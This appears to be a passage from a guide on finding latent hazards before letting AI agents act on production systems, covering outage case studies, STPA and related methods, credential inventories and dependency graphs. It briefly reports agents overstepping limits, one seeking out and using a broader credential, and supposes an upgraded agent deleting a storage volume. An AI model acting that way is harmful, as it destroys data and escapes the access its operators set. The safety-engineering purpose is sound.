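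In June 2025, Google's engineers turned off the new checks with an emergency switch within 40 minutes, though one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to roll out global data in steps and to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags, settings that turn a feature on gradually. It claimed that a flag would have let it catch the bug in staging, which seems true only if somebody had also tested a policy with blank fields there. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) notes that an emergency switch is often built on top of a feature flag, and that Google did not explain why this code had a switch but no flag.

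### A hidden size limit

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine learning model to tell human visitors from bots. The model takes about 60 features of each request as input. A database query produces the list of features every few minutes, and the program that handles the traffic reserves memory for at most 200 features.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed database permissions so that accounts could see some underlying tables. The query that produced a file of features did not specify which database it wanted, so it began returning duplicates. The file exceeded the program's limit, the program crashed, and visitors to many sites got error pages for about three hours. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the file had doubled in size and contained more than 200 features. Doubling the original 60 features would give only 120, so either the file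 more than doubled or its rows do not match the features one to one.

The limit was a barrier meant to stop the program from using too much memory. It was hazardous because the program crashed when a file was too long, though it could have rejected the file and kept the old one. Cloudflare did not say how old the limit or the query was. Tests missed the problem because the company sent configuration changes to the whole network at once, although it released software in stages, starting with its own employees (Cloudflare, 2026).

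The repairs Cloudflare listed on the day of the outage did not include staged releases for configuration. On 5 December, another instant configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then made staged releases its first priority. By May 2026, it had finished a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Its software now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one.

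### Evidence from larger samples

Four cases can't show which types of hazard are common. Two studies from before coding agents existed looked at many more failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures of five systems that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these 48, the software had correctly signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but other code handled it badly. Simple tests of that error-handling code could have found the fault in 58% of the 48.

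Cloudflare's crash eleven years later fits this pattern exactly. The disk erasure does not, and neither does Knight's failure, because Power Peg ran without signalling any error. Tests of error handling are therefore well worth doing, but they would have missed both.

Yuan and colleagues also found that 77% of the failures needed more than one event to set them off. The order of events mattered in 88% of those, so roughly two thirds of all the failures depended on a particular sequence. But 90% needed no more than three events, and nearly all could occur on three machines or fewer, so engineers can reproduce them without a copy of the whole system. The sample came from reports of software bugs, so it contains few of the configuration mistakes that users discuss elsewhere. The researchers left the age of the faulty code for future work, so the study doesn't show how long such hazards usually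 lie dormant.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, used 1,247 news stories and public postmortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015. That is about 2.7 publicly reported outages per service per year. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) collects data on the availability of web, cloud and gaming services. Such data are better for measuring how often services fail than for learning what was wrong beforehand. Mytton reviews cloud outages since 2016 and cites a study of Microsoft's Azure in which wrongly set constants, much like Cloudflare's limit, made up 7% of the bugs.

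Large technology companies are over-represented in this record. They have staff to write postmortems and customers who demand them, as after the AWS outage of October 2025. Even so, Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) concluded that providers more commonly give little or no commentary on their failures and sometimes don't admit to them. Knight's failure is so well documented because a regulator investigated it. A firm like the wholesaler would probably publish nothing, so the record may understate how much damage the same hazard does at such firms. Unlike Google, the wholesaler has no other installations to take over the traffic and no other copies of its data.

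### What carries over to agents

A command has the same effect whether a script or an agent sends it, so every hazard described above would be dangerous to an agent too. It is much harder to predict which of them an agent will set off. An engineer can read a script and list the commands it will run. An agent with $n$ commands available can run $k$ different ones in

$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

different orders. With 20 commands and sequences of three, that is 6,840 possibilities. Most of them are pointless and an agent won't choose among them at random, but nobody is going to inspect them all, and the study by Yuan and colleagues suggests that sequences of this length are enough to trigger most failures.

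Google values automation most for "well-scoped, known procedures" and warns that automation that rarely runs is particularly fragile. But companies often want agents for jobs that nobody has managed to turn into a procedure, and these jobs are likely to involve tools that staff seldom use.

Agents also run into hazards that an ordinary script would not. A script normally uses the credential its programmer gave it, whereas the agent at PocketOS went looking for another one. Scripts also don't draw on old wiki pages for advice, as the agent used by the engineer at Amazon did, and local customs don't affect what they do. A checklist based only on past script failures would leave out excessive credentials and bad or missing instructions, both of which have already been involved in agent incidents.

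The hazards of earlier automation carry over to agents more readily than the repairs do. Fixing a bug in a shared script fixes it for everyone who uses the script, but correcting an agent in one session may have no effect on the next. This is another reason to change the system the agent works in.

An agent may be safer than earlier automation in one respect, because it can read an error message that nobody designed as an alert, or notice that a list of machines is suspiciously empty, and stop. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, agents avoided the reported mistake in most runs even with the hazard present. But this variation between runs also makes agents harder to test, because an agent given the same task twice may go wrong only once. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found that 74% of the failures they studied were certain to recur with the right sequence of inputs, so a tester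 could reproduce them by repeating the sequence.

### The checklist

The first six hazard types below come from conventional automation and the last two from incidents with agents. The final column applies them to the wholesaler's nightly job.

| Hazard type | Known case | What to check | The wholesaler's nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant code | Knight Capital | What could still call code that nobody uses? | The rule for closed branches is obsolete, but any empty file still sets it off |
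| Empty input read as "everything" | Google's disk erasure | What happens with an empty list, file or filter? | The job deletes every record |
| Untested path reached by unusual data | Google Cloud | Has anyone tried blank, duplicate or malformed entries? | Nobody knows what an order with a blank quantity would do |
| Hidden size limit | Cloudflare | What happens when the input is larger than ever before? | Nobody knows how many orders the stock program can take at once |
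| Unreliable sign that deletion is safe | Google's storage cluster | What does the program treat as proof that data is unwanted? | A file without orders counts as proof that the branch has closed |
| Undo that fails | Knight Capital, Google's database test | Has anyone practised reversing the action? | The only remedy is to restore a backup, which nobody has tried |
| Credential that permits too much | PocketOS | What else can the credential do? | The job's token can delete the volume that holds the data and the backups |
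| Missing or outdated instructions | Amazon's wiki | What do staff avoid doing, and where is this written down? | No document mentions the dummy order |

Three of the eight entries, on dormant code, empty input and the unreliable sign, describe the same few lines of the job, and an engineer can confirm them by reading the code. The answers to the questions about blank quantities and the maximum number of orders also depend on the stock program, so the engineer will have to run the job on a copy to find them. The copy needs its own token and storage, because the present token works in both staging and production, and a test with an empty file could delete the live records.

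## Listing what the agent can reach and what could go wrong

A checklist of hazard types helps only if the engineer knows which files, tokens and commands to apply it to. The engineer therefore starts by listing everything the agent can reach, then works out when each command on the list would do harm. Both steps are best finished before anyone gives the agent a working credential.

### The inventory of reach

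The agent's configuration lists its tools, but the list can be misleadingly short, because a single entry such as "run a command" covers every program on the machine. The engineer should therefore write down what each tool can do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three labels the engineer could use: whether the tool reads, writes or executes, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. The paper argues that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, should require such labels. The protocol now has only a few optional hints, so the engineer usually has to read the tool's documentation or code.

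Most cloud providers and databases can produce a permission report, which lists what an account may do. The engineer should use this report to determine what the agent's credentials allow, and ignore what they were created for. The PocketOS token, for example, was meant only for web domains but allowed more than that. But a report normally covers one system, and if an account may take on another account's role, the second account's powers appear in a different report.

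Credentials that the agent could find are harder to list. A secret scanner searches files, including old versions in a code repository, for strings that look like credentials. It recognises some by their format and others by how random they look. A common measure of randomness is the entropy of the characters,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string that consists of character $i$. A random 40-character token of letters and digits scores well above 4 bits, while the password "stockroom" scores 2.6. A scanner that flags everything above 4 will find the token and miss the password. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 2.5, it will flag ordinary words in every file. Scanners also miss sign-ins saved in a browser and credentials that a machine requests only when it needs them. And a scanner finds a string without establishing what it opens, so each live credential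 it finds needs a permission report too.

The documentation usually lists which commands have no undo, but this can depend on the interface used, as it did with Railway's dashboard and API. The engineer should test the undo on a copy, through the same interface the agent will use.

Writing a harmless marked record in staging and looking for it in production is a better test of whether the two share data than relying on names. The test misses sharing that happens only at certain times, such as a monthly copy, and shared outside services, such as a mail server.

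The agent will also trust documents, including instruction files, wiki pages, code comments and its own notes from earlier sessions. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) count stored memory, such as these notes, among the places where hazards enter. Sorting documents by when they were last edited helps find neglected ones, but a page edited last week can also be wrong.

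Some safeguards exist only as custom and appear in no file, so the engineer has to ask people about them. It is better to ask staff what they would tell a newcomer never to touch, and what fails every day without anyone fixing it, than to ask for the safety rules, because they will recite the written ones. At the wholesaler, the question about daily failures leads to the dummy order, provided the engineer asks a clerk and not only the programmers. Interviews miss what former employees knew and habits so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on agents in the company's own operations, lists "capturing human operational memory" as part of the groundwork for showing that an agent is ready.

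Finally, the engineer can give the agent a read-only account and ask it to list everything it can open. This often turns up folders that no person would have thought of. But another session may turn up different folders, and the read-only account has different permissions from the one the agent will eventually use. Reading can also cause harm, because some message queues delete a message once a program has read it, and an agent that opens a file of passwords may copy them into its log.

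The wholesaler's inventory might look like this.

| Part of the inventory | What turns up | How the engineer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line and the web shop's order interface | The agent's configuration |
| Credentials held | The shared token, which can delete the storage volume | Permission report |
| Credentials within reach | The stock program's password, "stockroom", in an old script | Reading the script, after the scanner missed it |
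| Commands without undo | Deleting an order, deleting the volume | Documentation and a trial on a copy |
| Shared by staging and production | The mail server, so a test order sends a real customer an e-mail | A question to the web shop's developer |
| Trusted documents | A setup guide that still describes several branches | A read-only session with the agent |
| Customs | The dummy order | An interview with a clerk |

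The finished inventory lists every credential and where to find it, so it should not be stored anywhere the agent can read.

### STPA, step by step

Most commands in the inventory are harmless most of the time. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding the circumstances in which they are harmful. The analyst follows the steps in the *STPA Handbook*, starting with the losses people consider unacceptable and working down to individual commands.

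The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value and turns the answers into losses. The wholesaler could permanently lose its stock counts, prices or orders (L1), fail to deliver parts customers have ordered (L2), or leak customers' details (L3). A loss should not mention a component or a cause, because that would narrow the search too early.

Next come the hazards, in the handbook's strict sense. Three states of the whole system are enough for the wholesaler:

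- H1: The stock program's records do not match the firm's real orders and stock.
- H2: The firm has no intact copy of its records to restore from.
- H3: People outside the firm can read customers' details.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards and warn against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the hazards are meant to define what unsafe means. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. H2, for example, becomes the constraint that the firm must always have an intact copy of its records. Constraints can also cover what must happen once a hazard exists. For example, if the records are wrong, somebody must notice before the warehouse opens.

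The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, its current picture of what it controls. An agent's process model comes largely from the text it has received so far. At the wholesaler, the office manager instructs the agent, which sends commands to the web shop and the storage volume. The nightly job sends updates and deletions to the stock program. The agent gets back lists of orders and the output of its commands, and the manager gets the agent's closing message.

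Drawing this diagram already reveals two gaps. No information flows from the nightly job back to the agent, so the agent can't learn what the job will do with the file. The clerks control the file through the dummy order but have no connection to the agent. The accuracy of such a diagram depends on what the people drawing it know about the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithmic tools and how organisations govern them, had participants map the system themselves, then used the result in a full STPA.

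For each command in the diagram, the analyst now looks for unsafe control actions. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways:

- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas call the categories in this division provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a command or a situation in which a command does harm.

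| Command by the agent | Kind | Situation in which it is unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failed orders | Given | The dummy is among them and no new orders arrive before two in the morning | The job deletes every record (H1) |
| Delete the failed orders | Too early | A clerk has not yet re-entered real orders that failed | Customers' orders disappear (H1) |
| Put back the dummy order | Not given | The agent has deleted it and the file is empty | The job deletes every record (H1) |
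| Delete and recreate the volume | Given | The volume holds the only backups | The data and all copies are gone (H1, H2) |
| Restore the backup | Wrong order | The file is still empty and the job has not yet run | The job deletes the restored records (H1) |
| Keep the nightly job paused | Too long | The agent has finished but does not restart the job | The stock program misses new orders (H1) |
| Clear old error logs | Stopped too soon | The volume is still too full for the next backup | The newest copy is incomplete (H2) |
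| Send the order list to a supplier | Given | The list includes customers' names and addresses | Outsiders can read them (H3) |

The situation column lists facts about the system, not the agent's beliefs. "The agent thinks the dummy is rubbish" explains why the agent might delete it, but the deletion would be just as harmful if the agent knew what the dummy was for. The analyst keeps a row even when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might fail.

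The beliefs come in at the next step, when the analyst writes causal scenarios: accounts of how each unsafe control action could happen, or how a correct command could still end in harm. Google's reliability engineers, writing for USENIX, a computing association, sort these into four groups. For the agent's deletion of the dummy order, they would look roughly like this:

1. The controller behaves wrongly. The agent takes "clear the failed orders" literally.
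2. The feedback is wrong or missing. The list marks the dummy as failed, exactly like the others, and gives no hint of its purpose.
3. The command does not arrive. The agent notices its mistake and recreates the dummy, but the web shop holds new orders for review until morning.
4. The controlled process behaves wrongly. The job takes an empty file to mean that the branch has closed.

An analyst can inspect the rules an ordinary program uses to choose a command. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, notes that the steps need reinterpreting when the controller is a neural network. For agents based on language models, the simplest approach is to assume that the model will sometimes choose the wrong command. The analyst can then spend the time on the other three groups, where the causes are easier to find and change.

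Missing feedback deserves particular attention. The USENIX article describes a Google program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than it has. Engineers had concentrated on how the program calculated the new quota and knew less about the usage figures it received. In 2021, wrong figures for a critical service led the program to schedule a drastic cut. The program delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice, and the cut caused a significant outage. The case is a good illustration of what STPA looks for, but it is weak evidence that STPA predicts outages, because the engineers don't say whether they had analysed the program beforehand.

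The last step is to turn each scenario into constraints on particular parts of the system. The table's first row gives the constraint "the agent must not delete the dummy order," and the fourth scenario gives "the nightly job must not delete records just because a file is empty." The constraint on the job is more useful because it also protects the records if a clerk deletes the order.

### Two older methods

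In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a bottom-up method, the analyst lists every component, asks how each can fail and works out what would follow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as a structured examination of a planned or existing process. The analysts take each step, state what it should do, and apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to imagine how the step could deviate from that.

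HAZOP works well on the wholesaler's order file. With the guide word "none", the analysts ask what the job does with an empty file, and within minutes they find the firm's worst hazard. With "less", they ask whether the job would treat orders missing from a half-written file as cancelled, and with "late", whether it would treat a missing file like an empty one. An analyst using STPA also considers the empty file, but only after drawing the control structure.

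FMEA is better at finding the danger that ordinary wear poses to the backups. The disk is a component, it can fail, and its failure destroys the data and every copy. The table of unsafe control actions has no row for this because nobody gives a command. STPA does allow for faults in the equipment under control, but Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not typically capture purely physical relationships, such as how close together components are. Storing the data and its backups on the same disk creates that kind of relationship.

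FMEA is therefore the better choice for parts with well-known ways of failing, such as disks, power supplies and sensors, especially for checking whether a spare would survive. HAZOP suits processes in which something flows through fixed steps, such as a nightly import or a payment run. STPA is best when the same command can be right in one situation and disastrous in another, or when several people and programs control the same thing. Work with agents usually involves both. The wholesaler could reasonably use STPA for the agent, HAZOP for the order file and FMEA for the storage.

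The STPA handbook, co-written by the method's creator, Leveson, says that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios they found and many more, at much lower cost. But the handbook doesn't describe these comparisons and refers readers to workshop presentations instead. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) makes the more modest claim that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, which a careful HAZOP might also do. The Google engineers report that analyses taking some engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, but they don't say how many another method would have found in the same time. The case for using STPA with agents rests more on how well it fits commands that depend on context than on any measured advantage.

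### Applying STPA to tool calls

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to agents in January 2026. Their example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change an event and send e-mail. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting but reveals the appointment in its e-mail to the user's colleagues, although no attacker is involved and every tool works.

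The analyst lists the people affected, what they value and which behaviour would make them lose it. The analyst uses this list to write requirements in plain words, for example that notifications contain only essential details and that everyone invited hears of a change promptly. The analyst then rewrites each requirement as a rule that software can check. One rule bars an e-mail from containing data that is private to its recipient, and another requires one e-mail to each invited person directly after every change. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and, depending on the rules, allow it, block it, require a follow-up call or ask the user.

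As the researchers describe it, this analysis goes straight from losses to harmful behaviour, without modelling a control structure or going through the four kinds of unsafe control action. It is quicker than the handbook's version but probably misses more.

They checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system so that a program can search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside e-mail, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move events and notify people. This tested a model of the system, and the software to intercept a running agent's calls was still planned, so the paper is a proposal with a feasibility check. Its guarantee covers only harms that someone listed and data that someone labelled correctly. A rule could protect the wholesaler's dummy order only if someone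 had labelled that order as important, and anyone who knew enough to do that could have corrected the nightly job.

Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with one narrow job, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. *ARGOS* (2026), a proposal for deriving safety requirements for robots, raises the related objection that existing methods of automated hazard analysis take a fixed list of functions, such as "lift" and "navigate", while open-ended instructions create behaviour that is on no list. Starting from a list of what the agent can reach partly answers this objection, because a surprising instruction changes how the agent combines commands but not which commands its credentials permit. An analyst can therefore examine each destructive command without guessing what users will ask for. This approach can still miss harm that arises only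 from a combination of individually harmless commands, such as reading a calendar and then sending an e-mail.

### Letting a language model do the analysis

Few software teams do any of this, because it takes time and training. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argued that a language model could make it practical. They used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. From 20 groups of stakeholders, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

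The example contains useful findings, such as the hazard of recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. It also shows how long a list can grow when generating hazards takes almost no effort. Fifty is still at least five times the number the handbook recommends, and one of the 50, the lack of a central dashboard, is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50. The paper is a position paper with one worked example, and it does not compare the result with an analysis by people alone.

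Measurements of quality are mixed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites less favourable results. In one study, about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced needed correction by an expert. In another, between 19% and 37% of the scenarios that four models generated for HAZOP were valid. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ and the models have since improved.

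The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 1,000 test cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers in the car industry had produced. All the cases concern one fault, an engine or motor that delivers force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. The models were good at naming the people at risk. But when a judging model compared their accounts of the causal chain with the engineers' accounts, the best average score was 0.2 out of 1. The judge's ratings had agreed closely with engineers' ratings on a sample of outputs. The best score for assigning the official risk class was only 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally.

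When asked to reason step by step, the models wrongly decided that no special safety measures were needed in 41.0% of the cases that did need them, up from 14.9%. Wu and colleagues traced many bad hazard descriptions to a missing decisive detail of the situation. That is worrying for an analysis of latent hazards, which often depend on a single detail, such as a public holiday.

In July 2026, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), examined tools that use language models to carry out STPA. They list typical faults: the model cites a safety standard that does not exist or does not apply, writes constraints too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and leaves no record of which prompt produced which item. They then built a tool to prevent these faults. The model proposes the controllers and their commands, and ordinary software creates four slots for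 each command, one for each kind of unsafe control action. If controller $c$ has $a_c$ commands, the model must fill

$$4\sum_c a_c$$

slots, either with an unsafe control action or with a reason why none applies. Five controllers with six commands each give 120 slots.

This prevents the model from skipping a category unnoticed. It does not help with a controller that the model never proposed, such as the wholesaler's clerks, because that controller gets no slots. The software also handles failures in a questionable way. When one model's answers for eight slots were cut off, the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable" and added a note to its log. The analysis should record that nobody examined them.

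Tetteh and colleagues used five models to list unsafe control actions for an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety engineers scored the results, so the longer lists may reflect deeper analysis or only padding. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults. Giving the model 21 specific rules, such as to invent no standards and to make every constraint testable, raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme, but they did not use the requests to write the rules.

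The paper also reports an early trial in which the tool seemed to find all the hazards of its own design only with the fullest set of rules. That result did not hold up when the trial was repeated with settings that limit random variation. The version with no rules found six of the eight expected items, and the full version found three. A single run of such a tool is therefore a poor basis for deciding what is missing.

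Even a good draft may do harm if people see it too soon. Siddique argues that a model's draft narrows what engineers look for, draws their effort into checking what is there, and makes them doubt hazards that only they have noticed. In his theory these effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer working alone finds 60% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find

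$$1 - (1-0.6)(1-0.5) = 80\%.$$

Suppose the engineer reads the draft first, and the three effects leave 80%, 50% and 80% of the engineer's ability to find hazards. The engineer's own share then falls from 60% to about 19%, and the combined result is about 60%, no better than the engineer alone. Siddique offers a theory without an experiment, and his figure of 60% to 70% of effort going into checking is an estimate. Still, the people who know the system should write their own list first and then ask a model what they have left out, because this takes almost no extra effort.

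### Knowing when to stop

No list of hazards is ever complete. Siddique acknowledges that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure, and that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees of the same system. Lists built from past incidents are also biased. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which generates scenarios from voluntary reports by people in aviation, warns that such reports under-represent catastrophes because they favour hazards that somebody noticed and survived.

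A list can be incomplete even when further effort turns up nothing new. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) had models extract the elements of an STPA from a system description, using one to four prompts. The share of correct items found rose quickly and then levelled off at around 92%, so about one item in twelve was still missing even though further prompts added little. The missing items were at least in the document, whereas no number of prompts can extract a custom that nobody has written down.

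Two people working separately can get a rough idea of how much they have missed. If one finds $n_1$ hazards, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two people list 12 and 10 hazards, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The formula assumes that one person's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other found it. Two programmers who have never spoken to a clerk will both miss the dummy order, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. One of the two should therefore be someone who uses the system and did not build it.

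A team could reasonably stop searching for hazards when it has met three conditions. First, the team has checked every command in the inventory that nobody can undo against all four kinds of unsafe control action. Second, two people with different jobs have made separate lists. Third, a last session with someone new to the analysis has added no hazard that could lead to a serious loss. This rule is a judgement about when more searching is no longer worth the time, so a firm with more to lose should make it stricter.

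Analysts should record whatever parts of the system remain unexamined. The handbook already advises them to document any losses they leave out on purpose. For agents, the record should also include what the agent may do in the unexamined parts until someone examines them. Otherwise the agent will have full access to the parts that nobody understands. The wholesaler's record might begin like this.

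| Not examined | Reason | Until someone examines it |
|---|---|---|
| The stock program's own code | The supplier no longer exists | The agent may not send it commands |
| Sign-ins saved in the office manager's browser | The scanner cannot read them | The agent gets no access to that computer |
| The annual stocktake | Nobody has watched one since the inventory began | The agent does not run that week |
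| Combinations of more than three commands | There are too many | A person approves any deletion |

The record also needs a date and a list of changes that require repeating the analysis, such as a new tool, a new credential or the departure of an employee who knew the unwritten rules. A new model belongs on that list even if nothing else changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to deployed AI models, derives the constraint that safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities. If they fall behind, the operator must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. After a model upgrade, the wholesaler's agent, which used to give up when the volume was full, might work out how to delete and recreate the volume.

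## Tracing dependencies and working out how far a failure spreads

A table of unsafe control actions gives the immediate result of a bad command, such as a deleted record. The damage may spread to other programs that need whatever the agent has deleted, stopped or overloaded. Engineers call this spread a cascade. To estimate beforehand how far a cascade could go, they draw a dependency graph, in which every program, database or file is a point and every dependency is an arrow between two points.

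### Drawing the graph

The quickest way to trace dependencies is to read a program's settings, which usually name the database, mail server and other services it uses. A script can collect these names and map the dependencies. But settings record what developers intended. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) warns that documentation and configuration files may miss behaviour that appears only while the system runs, such as retries, fallbacks and background jobs.

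Engineers can also record which programs actually connect to each other. Trivedi and Pranava (2026), in *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, did this with eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system. Their 20 test services all ran under the same process name, so the researchers looked up each service's name from the port on which its process accepted connections, then attributed that process's outgoing connections to the service. From three minutes of traffic, they found 32 dependencies, which matched the known structure.

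They had written the 20 services themselves and sent steady traffic to each, so the test does not show whether the method finds links nobody knew about. Recording also slows programs down. In a different set of programs running near their machine's limit, it raised the median response time from 112 to 542 milliseconds. Trivedi and Pranava recommend recording at quiet times, but some dependencies may be used only at busy ones.

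Many networks also replace the addresses on data in transit, so a connection may appear to end at a gateway when the program is on a machine behind it. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding an identifier to one packet of each connection.

A request trace follows a single request, such as a customer's order, through every service that handles it. Each service writes an entry with its own name and a reference to the entry of the service that called it, and software turns each such pair into an arrow in a dependency graph. Traces show dependencies precisely, but a program normally produces them only if it contains tracing code. Landau and colleagues point out that old and third-party software often has none. The graph also goes out of date as developers change the programs, so *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) proposes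 rebuilding it whenever the code changes.

All these sources describe links that programs already use or that somebody has configured. An agent can create new links with any credential it finds. The engineer should therefore add the agent to the graph as a node, with an arrow to everything in the inventory of reach.

### Computing what is downstream

A call between two programs can carry trouble in both directions. If a web shop asks a stock program for a count, the shop suffers when the stock program is down, and the stock program suffers when the shop sends it too many requests or wrong data. It is therefore simplest to draw an arrow from A to B whenever trouble in A can cause trouble in B. Everything downstream of a component $x$ is then whatever one can reach from $x$ by following arrows. The calculation starts with $D_0 = \{x\}$ and repeats

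$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{v : \text{some } u \in D_k \text{ has an arrow to } v\}$$

until a round adds nothing new.

The set of programs that a failure could affect can be large. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a paper on agents that repair running systems, Bindschaedler used traces from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and at most 177. The set includes programs that would survive because they have a working fallback. Missing an arrow in the dependency graph is a more serious error than including these programs, because the set can then omit everything beyond that arrow.

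The same graph helps engineers restart programs in the right order. If the shop needs the stock program, an engineer starts the stock program first. When several programs need one another, directly or through others, the arrows between them form a circle and no such order exists. Software can find these circles about as quickly as it finds what is downstream.

### Dependencies that a graph misses

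Tracing software usually keeps only a sample of requests, so it can miss a dependency that few requests use. Bindschaedler checked his graph of a ten-service application against its known structure. Every dependency in the graph was real, but 6% of the application's dependencies were missing. When the software kept half the requests, only 46% of the dependencies were visible.

If a fraction $p$ of requests uses a dependency and the software keeps a fraction $s$ of them, the chance of seeing no example among $n$ requests is

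$$(1-ps)^n \approx e^{-nps}.$$

If a service handles a million requests a day, one request in 100,000 uses a particular dependency, and the tracing software keeps 1% of traces, the chance of missing that dependency is about 90% after one day and 5% after 30 days. These figures assume that the rare requests arrive at random. If only a year-end stocktake uses the dependency, a month of traces from the summer will miss it.

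Other dependencies come into use only during a repair. GitHub keeps its own source code on github.com, so an outage of the site could deprive its engineers of the code they need to fix it. They keep a mirror for that reason, but a repair script can still depend on the site. Suppose a database fault stops GitHub from serving downloads, and engineers run a script to fix the database. A script that works on an ordinary day could fail during the outage if it downloads a tool from GitHub, uses a tool already on the machine that checks GitHub for updates whenever it starts, or calls another internal service that does the downloading.

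GitHub acknowledges that its teams often discovered such circular dependencies only during an incident. It could not cut the machines off from github.com to test them, because they also served customers. Its engineers instead placed only the deployment script in a restricted group of processes and intercepted that group's address lookups. They can now block chosen domains for that script alone and log the exact command that tried to reach them. This can reveal a circular dependency before it causes an outage, but only if the script runs and the domain is on the block list.

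### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one database's address records disrupted AWS's services in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. No AI agent was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in unusual detail how the failure spread. All times here are Pacific.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs look up its name in DNS, which returns the addresses of load balancers, machines that distribute requests among servers. A program called the planner regularly wrote plans listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, applied the plans. AWS had given the enactor as few dependencies as possible so that it could help the system recover from any failure.

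Shortly before midnight, the following happened:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address. Its check was out of date by now, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one.
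4. The fast enactor had started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.
5. This removed every address from the record and left the system in a state in which no enactor could apply another plan.

The latent hazard was the gap between checking and acting, and the delay triggered it. The clean-up also took a plan's age as proof that nobody needed it, but age is an unreliable sign, as the empty disks were at Google. Agents are prone to both mistakes. An agent told to remove old files may list them, reason for a while, and then delete one that another program has since started using. In Bindschaedler's tests, agents took about 13 seconds to diagnose a fault and check a plan, so his system checks the plan's conditions again when it executes the plan.

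From 11:48 p.m., programs could not find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the address record as the cause by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the addresses by 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40.

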